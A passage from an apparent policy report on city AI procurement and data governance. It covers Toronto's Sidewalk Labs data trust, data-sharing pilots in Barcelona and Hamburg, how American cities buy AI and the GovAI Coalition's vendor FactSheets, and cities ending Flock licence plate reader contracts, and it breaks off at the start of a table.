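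### How the trust disappeared

On 31 July 2019, Waterfront Toronto had added a deadline to the contract, which would end if the two sides could not agree on a set of basic issues by 31 October. Waterfront Toronto's *Plan Development Agreement Threshold Issues* (2019), a letter dated 29 October, sets out the result. The agency's board considered the letter two days later.

Sidewalk Labs gave up the Urban Data Trust and agreed to stop using the term "urban data". Waterfront Toronto would lead on privacy and data under existing law and its own guidelines, and would enforce those guidelines by contract. Sidewalk Labs would store personal information in Canada. It also agreed not to start talks with governments about the project's privacy rules without Waterfront Toronto's consent, an unusual and useful condition given Alphabet's lobbying power. The parties again postponed deciding who would own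 the data.

Sidewalk Labs also ended up with worse terms on land. According to Waterfront Toronto's *Overview of realignment of MIDP threshold issue resolution*, the project shrank back to 12 acres, and Waterfront Toronto would hold a public competition to choose the developers who would work with Sidewalk Labs. The land would sell at market value, then about C$590 million.

Public pressure largely explains what Waterfront Toronto asked for. Residents had formed a campaign called #BlockSidewalk, and the Canadian Civil Liberties Association had sued the agency and all three governments in April 2019. The agency wrote that consultation feedback had informed its terms, and Beamish's letter had arrived five weeks earlier. Sidewalk Labs gave in because, under its contract, it had no project without approval by 31 October. The board's chair, Stephen Diamond, told journalists after the vote that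 the company's leaders "recognized that they had to move if they wanted to pursue a project", as quoted in The Logic's *Breaking down the deal between Sidewalk Labs and Waterfront Toronto*.

This is one of the clearer cases of a public body using a contract to make a powerful technology company back down. It worked because Waterfront Toronto had so far committed only to planning. A city that already depends on a vendor's software is rarely in that position.

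### The withdrawal in May 2020

Sidewalk Labs gave notice on 7 May 2020, and the agreement ended ten days later. The company's chief executive, Dan Doctoroff, blamed "unprecedented economic uncertainty" (quoted in Axios, *Alphabet's Sidewalk Labs drops Toronto smart city project*, 2020). He wrote that the project was no longer financially viable unless the company gave up core parts of the plan. Hackett doubted that the pandemic was the real cause (*Sidewalk Labs’ Toronto project was dead on arrival*, 2020).

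The formal ground for the notice was a clause that let either side leave if one of them refused to approve the plan or the contracts to carry it out. Waterfront Toronto had extended its deadline for a decision because of the pandemic, so the company was probably the side that refused.

Money seems to have been the main reason, but the pandemic was only part of the financial problem. Since October the company had been limited to a much smaller site at market prices. It had also said the project required a new light rail line, which no government had promised to pay for. The data trust can't have been the direct cause, because it had been dropped six months earlier.

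The exit terms protected Waterfront Toronto fairly well. It did not have to repay the planning money Sidewalk Labs had spent, and it kept the right to use the designs made for the site. But Toronto ended up with no data trust and no tested alternative. Ontario has since amended its freedom of information law to allow bodies outside government to manage data from several sources, which would remove one obstacle to a trust with a proper legal basis.

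### DECODE in Barcelona

Barcelona coordinated DECODE, an EU research project whose designers wanted people to control their data directly, without a trustee. Its central tool was a digital wallet that managed each person's decryption keys. In Bria's example, a resident could use the wallet to share her travel data with the city to improve public transport, but withhold it from insurers and advertisers.

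The team ran two pilots in the city. In one, residents put up sensors that measured noise and air quality in their neighbourhoods and sent the readings to Sentilo, the city's sensor platform. The technical problem was to store a constant stream of readings while letting each participant control who could see them. In the other, users of the Decidim participation platform got a dashboard, Barcelona Now, that combined sensor readings, health data and the city's open data. They could decide whether others could use their data for a given purpose, such as a policy proposal.

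These pilots are hard to judge. Bria described them in 2019, while they were still running, and did not give the number of participants or name a decision that the data had changed. There is no clear evidence that the wallet became a lasting city service. Decidim and Sentilo have lasted longer, but both are older than the pilots, so their survival is not evidence that DECODE succeeded.

Even with better software, a wallet would also be limited to data that a person produces and holds, such as readings from a sensor on her own balcony. It can't do much about a camera across the street, because the camera's owner has the footage and never asked for her key. The balcony sensor also picks up noise from the neighbours, and a trust or a rule has to deal with data that concerns many people at once.

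Bria had a larger plan, in which all the city's data would go into a municipal fund that every resident would co-own. Companies that built services on the data would pay a share of their profits. This would have been much closer to a trust, but it remained a proposal.

### Hamburg's New Hanse

Bria then took the idea to Hamburg, where she directed the New Hanse. The New Institute, a local research institute, launched the project with the city in 2021 to study how a city could get data that private companies already hold. Barcelona had obtained some such data from Vodafone through a contract clause, but few companies that collect data in a city's streets are also its suppliers.

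The practical part of the project was a competition called the Urban Data Challenge. It combined private and public data on micromobility (small vehicles such as shared scooters and bikes) to study how these vehicles move through the St. Pauli district. The New Institute's *Data sharing between public and private actors in the public interest* presents the competition as the core of the project. Getting companies to share data was an achievement, but these companies already had an interest in sharing, so the experiment could not show what happens when a company refuses.

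Even with willing companies, the work was slow because city departments, the data protection authority, the companies and the people with ideas for using the data all had to agree. Legal uncertainty was one of the main obstacles. The New Institute published the final report, *Governing Urban Data for the Public Interest*, in autumn 2023, after what Wray (2023) describes as a two-year programme. The report concludes that voluntary data sharing usually doesn't happen on a large scale.

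The report therefore recommends that cities make data sharing the default and oblige companies to take part. A city could do this through operating licences, its purchasing contracts, the terms of its tenders, or conditions on public funding. For scooters, the licence is probably the most useful, because a scooter company sells rides to the public and may never bid for a city contract. An AI vendor sells to the city, so the tender is the natural place to set the requirement.

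The New Institute also wants cities to set up a data intermediary. This could be just a contract between the city and a company, or a full organisation that pools the data and keeps it secure. It should be independent, non-profit and accountable, and it should try to take on any remaining legal risk. Taking on that risk would probably persuade more companies to share data than any appeal to the public interest, but someone, most likely the city, would have to pay when the intermediary gets the law wrong.

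Like Sidewalk Labs, the New Hanse built its rules around "urban data", which it defined as data from public space and data that arises from a city's purchasing or funding. The second part improves on Toronto's definition, because a contract or grant gives the city a clear reason to make demands. The first part, like Toronto's definition, has the problem of covering the garage owner's camera. The New Institute would balance the public interest against the need for confidentiality, for example by sharing only totals, but somebody would still have to decide how to balance them in each case.

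Hamburg did not commit to these rules when the report came out. In his foreword, Jan Pörksen, the head of the city government's central office, called access to private data "an intricate challenge" and wrote that the city looked forward to considering the findings in its digital strategies. There is no clear evidence that Hamburg has since made data sharing a general condition of its licences or contracts. The New Institute's page for *The New Hanse* now describes the project's aims in the past tense. The report's preferred solution was a general EU data-sharing law, which no city can pass.

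### What a trust could do about an AI system

None of the three projects produced a trust that governed the data of an AI system in use. The traffic lights in Quayside were never built, and the pilots in Barcelona and Hamburg were about sharing data, not supervising software that makes judgements about people. The New Institute's *Urban data sharing for the public interest* (2022) described practical examples as rare "even at the city level". It is unclear whether any city has set up a working trust for AI data since then.

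If a city did set up a data trust, the trust's main power would be over which data goes into an AI system. Trustees could refuse to let a vendor train a model on residents' records, or allow it for only one purpose. They would have much less power after training, because the vendor would keep the model, as it can under Amsterdam's data clause. The access agreement would therefore need to require a vendor that broke the terms to delete or retrain the model.

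A trust might be more useful for testing. It could hold the kind of records that Amsterdam used to test Smart Check for bias, run a vendor's model on them and publish the error rates for each group. The vendor would never see the records, and the department that bought the model would not be the one evaluating it.

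## American cities' purchasing routes and the GovAI Coalition's vendor forms

Audit rights, data clauses and a data trust's access rules all depend on an agreement negotiated with the vendor, but American cities often get AI without negotiating one. Between December 2023 and June 2024, Johnson and colleagues interviewed 19 employees of seven cities about how cities buy AI in practice. Some were responsible for reviewing AI but could not see which tools their colleagues were already using.

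Most of the 19 employees worked in IT or innovation departments. Each described an AI purchase step by step in an interview of 60 to 90 minutes. The researchers also read purchasing handbooks, AI policies and contract templates, partly to check the interviews. They promised anonymity to both the cities and the employees, which probably produced franker answers but prevents others from checking the accounts against the contracts. They found the cities through personal contacts, and most were large. They did not interview vendors. Small cities may well be in a weaker position than the study suggests, because their employees were less likely to know where to get help.

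### Purchases below the threshold, free tools and gifts

City employees can usually make small purchases at their own discretion with a city payment card. A procurement director defended the purchase threshold to the researchers as a way to "triage risk" by price. That works for office furniture but works badly for AI, because a cheap tool can do a lot of harm. One city ran a generative AI pilot for $5. If a caseworker uses a cheap chatbot to summarise a family's file, a mistake in the summary could matter far more than a fault in a $50,000 lawnmower.

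An IT director whom the study calls Adrian said his department had little oversight of purchases below the threshold and often learned of them only afterwards. Staff in his city could get and use free and low-cost AI tools without telling anyone. Departments such as the police didn't have to consult the IT department about technology purchases.

Free tools are even harder to track because there is no payment to record. An employee accepts the vendor's standard terms, usually with a click, and the city has no say in them. Adrian recalled a colleague who used a free transcription tool without proper consent for the data it collected. The recordings could have revealed residents' details or confidential city business, and the vendor could have used them to improve its models.

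Cities receive some AI as gifts from companies, foundations or universities. Johnson and colleagues mention that the data company Palantir let New Orleans use its predictive policing software as a "philanthropic gift". A city that bases its level of scrutiny on price would review that software no more closely than any other free product.

Cities can close this gap. One of the seven cities sends anything involving a company through a central review and requires a contract describing the work, even for a donation. This is inconvenient for an employee who only wants to try a transcription tool, but it lets the city refuse a gift before a department depends on it.

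### Piggyback contracts and AI in existing software

A city can also skip its own tender by buying under a contract that another government has already negotiated, known as a piggyback contract. This saves a great deal of work and raises few problems for purchases such as printers, but cities often don't renegotiate the terms. If the first government didn't ask for an audit right, every city that joins the contract will probably lack one too.

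Vendors also add AI to software that a city already uses. The city may have reviewed the security of a video-meeting service when it bought the service years ago. When the vendor adds a feature that listens to meetings and writes notes, there is no new purchase to trigger another review. One city in the study was so uncomfortable with Zoom's AI notetaker that it stopped paying for Zoom.

That was possible because a city can hold its meetings on another service. Dropping the software that handles a city's email, documents or payroll is much harder. Six of the 19 employees described struggling to switch off AI features in systems their cities needed. A clause that keeps new AI features off until the city turns them on would help, but the city has to get it into the contract before the features exist. Vendors of standard office software rarely need any one city's business enough to rewrite their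 terms.

Johnson and colleagues conclude from what city employees told them that most AI reaches cities by routes that avoid a formal tender. This may be right, but they did not count purchases, and employees could be badly wrong about their own city. One said hers had never bought anything related to AI, while her colleagues said it had.

New York's public list of algorithmic tools gives a rough idea of how much AI the city acquires without a tender. Slightly under half of the tools with an outside partner came only through a free arrangement or a publicly available product. The true share acquired without a tender could be higher, because the list doesn't show how many of the paid tools cost less than the purchase threshold or came under another government's contract. A reform that only rewrites tender documents will therefore miss a lot of AI.

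### What vendors refused

Some vendors did not cooperate even when cities negotiated contracts. Employees told Johnson and colleagues about vendors that refused to disclose a model's weights or training data, or to say whether the training data contained copyrighted material. Two employees could not find out whether a vendor would train its models on city data, and three said vendors would not let the city opt out of such training.

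Three employees had asked for accuracy figures broken down by demographic group but had not received them. Amsterdam used this kind of information to discover that its welfare model wrongly flagged some groups more often than others. Vendors often cited intellectual property when they refused requests. Vendors can reasonably protect a model's weights on those grounds, since a competitor could copy them, but an error rate for women or older people reveals almost nothing about how the model works, so intellectual property is a poor reason to withhold it. A vendor may instead be refusing because it never measured the rate or because the result is unfavorable.

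A city with enough data could calculate some of these figures itself. But three employees said vendors had refused to hand over data collected on residents or city staff. It is unclear whether the contracts in these cases gave the city ownership of the data.

Some vendors behaved much better. One company openly described the limits of its autonomous drones, which led the city, without any dispute, to change its rules to keep the drones out of conditions in which they were inaccurate.

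Other cities got little information because they had not asked for it. One city bought a chatbot without discussing the risk of false answers with the vendor. Even staff who asked good questions could be unsure how to use the replies. A privacy manager said her department requested R-squared, a measure of how closely a model's predictions match real results, but did not know what value would be good enough. The reform guides she could have consulted leave such thresholds to each city by design.

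After one city bought a gunshot detection system, the vendor provided neither test results nor advice on how to test it, so the staff invented their own measures. Four of the 19 employees had evaluated AI themselves, while seven thought this was the vendor's job. Johnson and colleagues would give most of this work to the city. They are probably right, since a vendor has little reason to look hard for its own failures, but a small city may have nobody who can do it. Such a city could at least require the vendor to supply the records needed for a test, and it could share the cost of a tester with neighbouring cities.

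Several employees were frustrated that they had to bargain for such basic information. They thought a company should have to disclose certain facts, such as how it will use residents' data, before it may sell to anyone. Such a requirement would take legislation, and it would also apply to the free tools and small purchases that contract terms never cover.

### Reviewers who could block a purchase

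One city in the study did refuse to buy a product, after the vendor said that basic information about its model's performance was "proprietary". The city's council had adopted a policy requiring an AI review before any purchase. Under that policy, the vendor's answer was unacceptable, so the official in charge, whom the study calls Rebecca, rejected the product without having to persuade the department that wanted it.

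In other cities, reviewers could only advise. Johnson and colleagues report that many purchases there went ahead even though the vendor had not met the city's standards. A vendor has little reason to answer difficult questions if it knows the department requesting the tool can ignore the reviewer.

Rebecca's refusal is among the clearest examples of a city using its position as a customer to protect residents. Refusing was easiest at that point because the city had not yet signed anything and no department relied on the product. The refusal kept one system out of one city, but there is no sign that the vendor later disclosed the figures or improved the model.

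Three of the seven cities had set up an AI review separate from the normal tender process. An employee who wants a tool fills in a form, and IT specialists assess the risks. Because the review doesn't depend on price, it can cover free and cheap tools. Some cities impose further conditions on high-risk systems, such as rules for staff, public reporting and regular checks after launch. One reviewer promised next-day approval for anything low-risk. Speed matters because employees who expect to wait two months for permission to use a chatbot will be tempted not to ask.

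Reviewers can only assess the AI systems they hear about. One city built the review into its central purchasing system, so staff there were fairly confident of catching any AI that came through it. Few of the other cities had such a system, and even a good one won't detect an employee using a free chatbot in a browser. In many cities, staff were encouraged to reduce the risks they found in the assessment, but the purchase could go ahead even if they didn't.

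Johnson and colleagues suggest giving reviewers explicit power to reject a system that could cause harm. This costs almost nothing and would probably do more than adding more questions for vendors. An overcautious reviewer could block useful tools, so a city might let departments appeal to a senior official, who would be accountable for overruling the review.

### The GovAI Coalition's form and contract terms

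Cities that may lack the bargaining power to get answers on their own are harder to ignore when several hundred of them ask for the same thing. The GovAI Coalition, a network of public agencies that began in San José, California, in 2023, is the main American attempt to organise them. It launched publicly in March 2024 with more than 150 member agencies and a first set of templates. It has since grown to over 600 public-sector organisations, and more than 50 vendors also take part.

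The coalition's best-known template is the AI FactSheet, a form of 23 open questions for vendors about an AI product. The questions cover, among other things, the product's purpose, training data, testing and performance, and what the vendor has done about fairness. A city can make the form part of a tender or use it in early talks. The coalition also keeps a searchable registry of completed forms, and a vendor that wants to join must submit one.

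The GovAI Coalition's Vendor Agreement is a set of terms that a city attaches to its contract. Johnson and colleagues list three of the vendor's main duties: to prepare a plan for responding to AI incidents, to repair the problems that incidents reveal, and to give the city a way to monitor and audit the system's performance.

Suppose a city's housing chatbot starts telling tenants that they have ten days to contest an eviction when they have thirty. Monitoring gives the city a chance to notice before a tenant misses the deadline. The response plan should specify whom the city calls and who warns the tenants who got the wrong answer. The duty to repair requires the vendor to correct the error. New York had no publicly known agreement of this kind with the vendors of its business chatbot, which gave illegal advice for almost two years.

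Most of the seven cities preferred to adopt only the parts of the templates that mattered most to them. This is reasonable for a city that is buying automatic captions and doesn't need an elaborate incident plan. But some combinations don't work well. For example, a city that keeps the right to audit but drops the vendor's duty to repair can prove that a chatbot is wrong and still have to pay to correct it.

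Letting members choose which terms to adopt also weakens the case for a coalition. A vendor can build one set of tools to satisfy 600 members that demand the same audit right, but if each member wants different terms, the vendor has to negotiate city by city again and can ask each to drop the clause the vendor likes least. A short set of mandatory terms, with optional ones for riskier systems, would preserve more of the coalition's bargaining power.

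The greater limitation is that the agreement applies only when a city negotiates a contract, and the form only when the city can require a vendor to complete it. Neither applies when an employee signs up for a free chatbot.

### What vendors wrote on 39 FactSheets

Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure or Marketing?*, examined how vendors use the form. They analysed 39 completed FactSheets that the coalition had received by October 2025, and interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies. They also cite an estimate that hundreds of vendors have used the form. That seems inconsistent with a collection of 39, though cities may have others in their own files.

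Two researchers scored the answers with a rubric from the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American non-profit that works on digital rights. An answer got 1 if it gave little or no relevant information, 2 if it was partly informative and 3 if it was specific.

Vendors did best at explaining what their products were for and the limits on their use, with 16 of the 39 getting the top score. They did much worse on training data, where 22 got the lowest score and 10 the middle one. One vendor wrote that its data was "collected with proprietary methods". Another had used "tens of thousands of images" but did not describe them. In a typical middle-scoring answer, a company whose software reviews building permits said it had trained the software on old project files from municipal permit departments, but not which ones. A city with steep hillsides and wooden houses would want to know whether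 any of those files came from a similar place.

The answers on performance were worse still. Of the 39 vendors, 21 gave no results, though most of these mentioned a measure such as accuracy. No vendor got the top score, which required both results and an explanation of how the vendor obtained them. One chatbot company reported "90% response accuracy based on internal testing" without describing the questions. Another wrote that its chatbot currently scored 79.5 per cent against a target of 90. This was unusually candid but still hard to use, because a buyer could not tell how difficult the test had been.

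Several vendors answered the question about performance with claims about saving time. One reported that its product cut report-writing time by 70 to 90 per cent. That figure would interest a finance department, but it doesn't measure whether the reports are accurate, which may matter more to the people they describe.

The rubric measures how much a vendor disclosed, regardless of whether the practice was good. One company got full marks on training data for explaining that it trains its writing assistant on text from people with free personal accounts, after removing identifying details. That practice should worry any city whose staff use the free version for work.

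The 39 vendors had also chosen to take part in a scheme that asks for disclosure. Companies that did not take part probably disclose less, so disclosure across the whole market may be worse than among these 39.

### Why vendors answer vaguely

Vendors gave the researchers several reasons for their caution, some of them good. The coalition publishes many of the forms, and public records laws may let a competitor request the rest. One vendor said that whatever it wrote "could get right into your competitor's hands". Small companies without lawyers were especially nervous about this.

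Publication also turns the form into an advertisement. The registry may be the first place a city comes across a product, and one vendor wanted to "maximize the eyeballs" on its entry. A company with that aim will write about efficiency and leave out the cases where its software fails. Some public employees had little interest in technical detail. A finance specialist reported not caring how a product worked as long as it solved the problem.

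Other vendors did not have the information, since many build their products on another company's large model and cannot find out what data that company used. The FactSheet is designed for vendors who can see the whole system, which is less and less often the case. One sensible suggestion from the interviews was to add standard entries for widely used models, so that vendors would only have to describe what they had added or changed.

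A second, confidential form would address some of the worry about competitors. The city could publish the product's purpose, risks and overall error rates, and show the details of the vendor's methods only to its reviewers. Amsterdam's contract terms make a similar distinction. Whether an American city can keep those details confidential depends on its state's public records law, so it should check the law before promising confidentiality.

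### A form as the start of a conversation

Kuehnert and colleagues argue against abandoning the FactSheet despite the low scores. They say people expect too much of a form that vendors fill in voluntarily and in public, and that it is more useful for starting a conversation. An employee at one agency described a vendor that answered imperfectly but honestly because it did not feel that the city was trying to trap it. The two sides could then work on the weak points together.

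A city can also follow up a poor answer with a better question. One vendor wrote that it dealt with bias by requiring human review. A city could ask who reviews the cases, how many each person handles in an hour and how often they overrule the software. Another vendor said that when its product performs badly depends entirely on how it is used. The city could describe its own use and ask again.

This defence is partly convincing. It is useful for a city to know before signing that a vendor has left the field for error rates blank, and that it still won't fill it in after a reminder. But the conversation needs an employee with the knowledge and time to ask follow-up questions, and a vendor with a reason to reply. The refusals that city employees described in the earlier interviews also happened in conversations, and in cities where reviewers could only advise, many of those conversations ended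 with the purchase going ahead.

Vague answers also weaken a contract that includes the completed form. A vendor's claim of 90 per cent accuracy "based on internal testing" may still be true if its chatbot gets only 60 per cent of residents' questions right. The city would do better to require a minimum score on its own test, as New York could have done with its business chatbot.

Kuehnert and colleagues likewise advise cities not to rely on the form for technical evaluation, and to add independent audits, trial runs or tests. They volunteered in the coalition during their research and worked with its leaders as partners. This gave them unusually good access and perhaps some reason to be lenient, but the scores they published are unflattering.

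### Certification and shared contracts

Many city employees would rather have someone else vet products. They already look for certificates, such as those based on ISO standards, as a sign that a company is well run. These certificates are useful for matters like data security, but they don't show whether a chatbot gives correct answers about eviction, and no comparable certificate covers that.

Kuehnert and colleagues asked public employees about a "GovAI Stamp of Approval", with higher levels for vendors that filled in their FactSheets better. A badge might well persuade vendors to write more. But the coalition checks the forms mainly for completeness, so the badge could reward a company for fluent answers about a product that nobody outside the company has tested. The researchers advise the coalition not to base certification on the FactSheets alone. Any certificate would also need an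 expiry date or a new test after major updates, because the vendor may change the model a month after being certified.

A cheaper measure is for cities to tell each other how a product has performed. A procurement officer could phone a counterpart in another city who has used the same permit software for a year and ask what went wrong. The answers would be informal, but the counterpart would have no product to sell. Kuehnert and colleagues suggest that the GovAI Coalition support such exchanges.

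Pooled buying could go further, because a government that piggybacks on another's contract gets its good terms as well as its bad ones. If a large city or a state negotiates a contract for permit software with the full Vendor Agreement attached, a town of 20,000 that joins the contract gets the audit right and the vendor's duty to repair without employing an AI specialist. The town would still need to know how to use those rights, and it should check whether it can enforce them itself or has to ask the government that signed first. The coalition's registry helps buyers find products but doesn't supply a contract like this.

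### Pauses in Seattle and Portland

Seattle's previous administration had planned to give staff across the city access to Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant for office work, from late February 2026. The new mayor, Katie Wilson, paused the plan so that it would reflect her administration's priorities, according to KNKX (2026). The city's IT department had found the tool especially useful for drafting documents and summarising meetings, so the pause was not the result of a failed test.

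The school board in Portland, Oregon, which is separate from the city government, normally has to approve only contracts above $150,000. In June 2026 it decided that every contract related to generative AI would need its approval in advance, whatever the price, until it had adopted an AI policy (Willamette Week's *School Board Pauses Generative Artificial Intelligence in PPS* (2026)). Other public bodies could copy this simple rule, but it would not stop a teacher from using a free chatbot, for which there may be no contract to approve.

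Portland's city council is considering a broader measure, proposed by its president, Jamie Dunphy, that would pause new AI software for about a year (OPB, *Portland considers yearlong moratorium on AI software*, 2026). The city also could not renew its current AI pilots unless the council granted an exemption. Systems that the city considers low-risk, such as software that sorts email or defends against cyberattacks, would be exempt.

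Portland already has rules for AI. A spokesperson told OPB that the city reviews every new tool and scrutinizes riskier products more closely. Dunphy doubts that city departments apply these rules consistently, and he has some evidence. The city administration had allowed other departments to use Copilot since April 2026 but had explicitly barred the police. In October the newspaper Street Roots reported that the police planned to use it anyway.

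Dunphy also wants time to set up the City of Portland's new data and privacy office, which the council has already created. The office is meant to protect residents' privacy and reduce risks such as the use of their data to develop AI, but by late November 2026 the city had not hired a director for it. In a statement reprinted in Z100 Portland's *Portland City Council To Consider AI Pause* (2026), Dunphy said the office could not yet review technology contracts. He added that his staff had spent a year asking how the existing reviews worked and were not satisfied with what they found.

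The case for waiting is fairly strong, because Portland would otherwise be signing contracts that the responsible office can't check. But a pause could also delay useful tools. The city has been exploring one to help people apply for building permits, for example, and without it applicants might struggle with the forms for another year. A permanent rule requiring the office's approval for every high-risk system might achieve much the same with less disruption, provided the city hired the director.

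A pause would be easiest to enforce against new contracts and much harder when a vendor adds an AI feature to software that thousands of employees already use. The dispute over Copilot also suggests that someone needs to check whether staff obey a ban. If the office still has no director when the year ends, the city will be in the same position as before the pause.

The council took up the proposal on 2 December 2026 and spent almost an hour on it, according to the agenda in Windowbox's *Portland City Council AM Session transcript, Dec 02, 2026* (2026). There is no sign yet of a final vote. Oregon's governor, Tina Kotek, had ordered a statewide framework in September for assessing the safety of AI that the state may buy. If the state writes the framework's standards into its contracts, Portland and smaller cities could get the same terms by buying under those contracts.

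## Licence plate readers and the limits of data ownership clauses

American cities seem to have ended more contracts for automated licence plate readers than for any other AI product. Most of the cameras involved come from Flock Safety, an Atlanta company that has contracts with more than 5,000 law enforcement agencies, according to Michigan Public (2026). Flock's customers normally own the data from their cameras, but several have discovered that agencies they never approved could search it.

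### How a plate reader network works

A Flock camera stands beside a road and photographs the back of each passing car. Capitol News Illinois explains that software reads the plate and detects the make, model and other details. A detective without a plate number can therefore search for a red pickup that passed a certain junction on Tuesday night. If a plate is on a list of stolen cars or wanted people, police get an alert almost immediately. The system also stores when and where every other car passed, although police suspect almost none of the drivers of anything.

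The records go to Flock's servers. Each police department chooses in its account settings who else may search its records, from a few neighbouring departments to every customer in the state or the country. The national option is reciprocal, so a department that wants to search other departments' cameras nationwide has to open its own.

Police searched data from Syracuse, New York, 4.4 million times in one year through such a setting, according to the ACLU (2026), a civil liberties group. The number is less alarming than it sounds, because a nationwide search for one stolen car in Texas also counts as a search of Syracuse's cameras. But if the car had been in Syracuse, the officer in Texas would have seen the result without anyone in Syracuse first checking the reason for the search. The ACLU also warns that a department with access can run searches for an agency without it, such as Immigration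 and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which carries out deportations.

### What the contract settles

Under Flock's standard terms, the customer owns the images and plate records. Flock gets a licence to use them to run the service and a permanent right to use anonymised data to improve its products, including by training its software. Flock may also disclose images if it believes in good faith that a legal process or an emergency requires it.

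This ownership clause is fairly strong and similar to the one in Amsterdam's terms for algorithms. But who can look at the records from day to day depends on the sharing settings in the software on Flock's servers. A city that owns every record can still give the wrong people access if those settings are wrong.

City ownership can also expose the data, because records that belong to a city may be public records, which anyone can request, including a man trying to track his former wife. Mountlake Terrace, in Washington State, ended its contract over concerns about public records, according to the Institute for Justice (2026), a law firm that campaigns against plate readers and tracks cancelled contracts.

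A limit on how long Flock keeps images probably protects drivers better than ownership of the data does, because nobody can search a deleted record. Fortune (2026) reports that Flock has cut its default retention period from 30 days to seven. But a department that finds a car within the seven days can save the result in its own files.

Leaving a Flock contract can be slow. Everett, also in Washington State, signed an agreement with Flock that ran until 30 July 2026. The City of Everett's *Flock Safety Order Form A-1.A* (2025) lists a total price of $500,000. Under contract terms the city published, either side can prevent a renewal by giving notice at least 30 days before the term ends. To leave earlier over a serious breach, the city must give 30 days' written notice, and the contract continues if Flock fixes the breach in that time. After the contract ends, Flock removes its equipment within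 a "commercially reasonable" period.

Giving Flock thirty days to repair a breach makes sense for a broken camera, but much less sense if Flock has given an outside agency unlawful access. Flock could end that access within the thirty days and keep the contract, and the agency would still have whatever it had found.

Automatic renewal can also make leaving expensive. Northeaster reports that Columbia Heights, a suburb of Minneapolis, had a 12-month contract that renewed automatically in May 2025 for 24 months, which the city paid for in advance. When the city decided in 2026 to stop using its 12 cameras, it had already paid for roughly another year.

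Some cities negotiated better terms. Arlington Heights, near Chicago, has a contract that penalizes Flock for misusing local data, according to the Daily Herald's *Effort to reconsider Flock contract in Park Ridge comes up short*. Nearby Park Ridge approved eight cameras for one year at $24,000. The one-year term may be as useful as the penalties, because Flock has to persuade the city to renew every summer.

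### Evanston and the federal pilot

Evanston, another Chicago suburb, had 19 Flock cameras. State law should have protected their data, since Illinois had barred the sharing of plate data for investigations of abortion or immigration status since 2023.

In June 2025 the Illinois secretary of state, Alexi Giannoulias, ordered an audit of Flock. His office said that police in Texas had illegally used Illinois data to look for a woman because of an abortion, according to ABC7 Chicago's *License plate reader company under investigation in Illinois speaks out*. Flock disputes that account. The auditors then found that Flock had given US Customs and Border Protection access to Illinois cameras, and Giannoulias ordered the company to end that access, as Citizen Newspaper Group's *Giannoulias’ Audit Finds License Plate Reader Company in Violation of State Law* reports.

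Giannoulias announced this on 25 August. The same day, Flock's chief executive, Garrett Langley, said the company had paused its pilot programmes with the border agency and Homeland Security Investigations the previous week. Giannoulias did not say the searches concerned immigration, according to an Associated Press report reprinted by the Maryland Coordination and Analysis Center as *License plate camera company halts cooperation with federal agencies*. A Flock spokesperson suggested to the Illinois Times that they might have concerned human trafficking. The purpose of the searches affects how much harm they did but not how much control Evanston had, because a city can't refuse a search it doesn't know about.

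Evanston switched off all 19 cameras on 26 August and gave notice that it would end the contract a month later. *City Deactivates Flock Cameras & Terminates Contract* (City of Evanston, 2025) cites Flock's admission that it had run the federal pilot without separate permissions to ensure that users complied with local rules. Evanston's police kept the right to search other agencies' data until the contract ended, although the city no longer shared its own.

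Flock later put its cameras back up in Evanston. The city covered them with plastic sheeting to make sure they weren't photographing plates, according to the Chicago Tribune's *After Evanston fires Flock, it reinstalls license-plate reader, so Evanston covers them*. Flock normally owns the cameras it installs, so a city that owns the data can't necessarily take them down and keep or scrap them.

Changing vendors would not have solved the problem either. Within weeks Giannoulias found that the border agency also had access to plate data from Forest Park, whose police used a system from Motorola Solutions (Citizen Newspaper Group's *Giannoulias’ Audit Uncovers Forest Park Police Department Sharing License Plate Reader Data*).

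### Mountain View and the sharing settings

Mountain View, California, installed its first Flock camera in 2024. State law bars Californian police from sharing plate data with federal or out-of-state agencies. The city's policy was stricter and allowed access only to Californian departments that its own police had approved.

An internal audit showed that the settings had not matched the policy. Nationwide search had been on for a time in 2024, and federal agencies had used it. The Mountain View police say Flock turned it on without their permission. Statewide search had been on for 29 of the 30 cameras, which let departments the city had never approved run about 600,000 searches, according to a letter from the Berkeley Police Accountability Board (2026) to its own city.

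As in Syracuse, most of the 600,000 searches were probably for cars that had never been near the city. But the statewide setting had been wrong for well over a year before anyone in Mountain View noticed. The police could have found the error much earlier by looking at the list of agencies in the search log. Doing this monthly takes an hour and needs no new contract rights.

The city acted quickly once it knew what had happened. The police chief switched the cameras off on 2 February 2026, and the council voted unanimously on 24 February to end the contract. The city also deserves credit for finding the fault itself, unlike Evanston, though it did so too late to undo any of the searches.

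A contract could have helped in both cities if it had covered access as well as ownership. It could require the city's written consent before Flock changes a sharing setting or lets a new kind of user into the network, and automatic notice whenever a setting changes. It could also set a fixed payment for each day of unauthorised access, so the city would not have to prove a loss. A city that joins a piggyback contract would need to add these terms itself.

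Such terms would still not control what an approved neighbouring agency does with the data. The Institute for Justice reports that the council in Hutto, Texas, stopped using Flock because the city's police policies did not bind partner agencies. The council in Oxford, Ohio, considered keeping the cameras with added safeguards but voted 6–1 in August 2026 to end its Flock contract. Council member Bill Snavely said the city trusted its own police but was concerned about other departments, according to WYSU's *Oxford terminates Flock contract while other Butler County residents protest* (2026).

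### What happened when cities told Flock to stop

Cambridge, Massachusetts, removed its 16 Flock licence plate readers in late October 2025. A month later, Flock's technicians installed two more without the city's knowledge. Flock reported this to the city. The cause was an old work order that should have lapsed when the city closed its account. The City of Cambridge (2025) called the installation a "material breach" and ended the contract.

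Something similar happened in Eugene, Oregon, where Flock reactivated a camera after the police had ordered it turned off. The police heard about it from a resident, according to the Berkeley Police Accountability Board. In December 2025 Eugene demanded that Flock return the city's data and remove all 57 cameras by the 12th. Flock had not replied by 8 December, when the city manager read the notice to the council, according to Lookout Eugene-Springfield (2025).

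The explanation in Cambridge is believable, since a company with thousands of customers will lose track of some work orders. But a city can't verify from outside whether a camera on a pole is off, or whether Flock has deleted its records. A contract should set a date for removal, require written confirmation of deletion and allow the city to take down any camera that remains. Everett's terms leave the removal date open by allowing a "commercially reasonable" period.

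### How many governments have left

Three organisations that oppose the cameras have published counts. The EFF, a digital rights group, counted places that ended or rejected Flock programmes in 2025. Secure Justice's *Flock Termination Tracker* includes suspensions and dates each case by the vote or announcement, not by when the cameras were switched off. TechSpot's *Cities are dropping Flock's surveillance cameras at a record pace* (2026) gives the tracker's total for the end of August 2026. The Institute for Justice has the strictest published counting rule because it excludes places that only paused their cameras or switched to another vendor.

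| Count | Period | What it includes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
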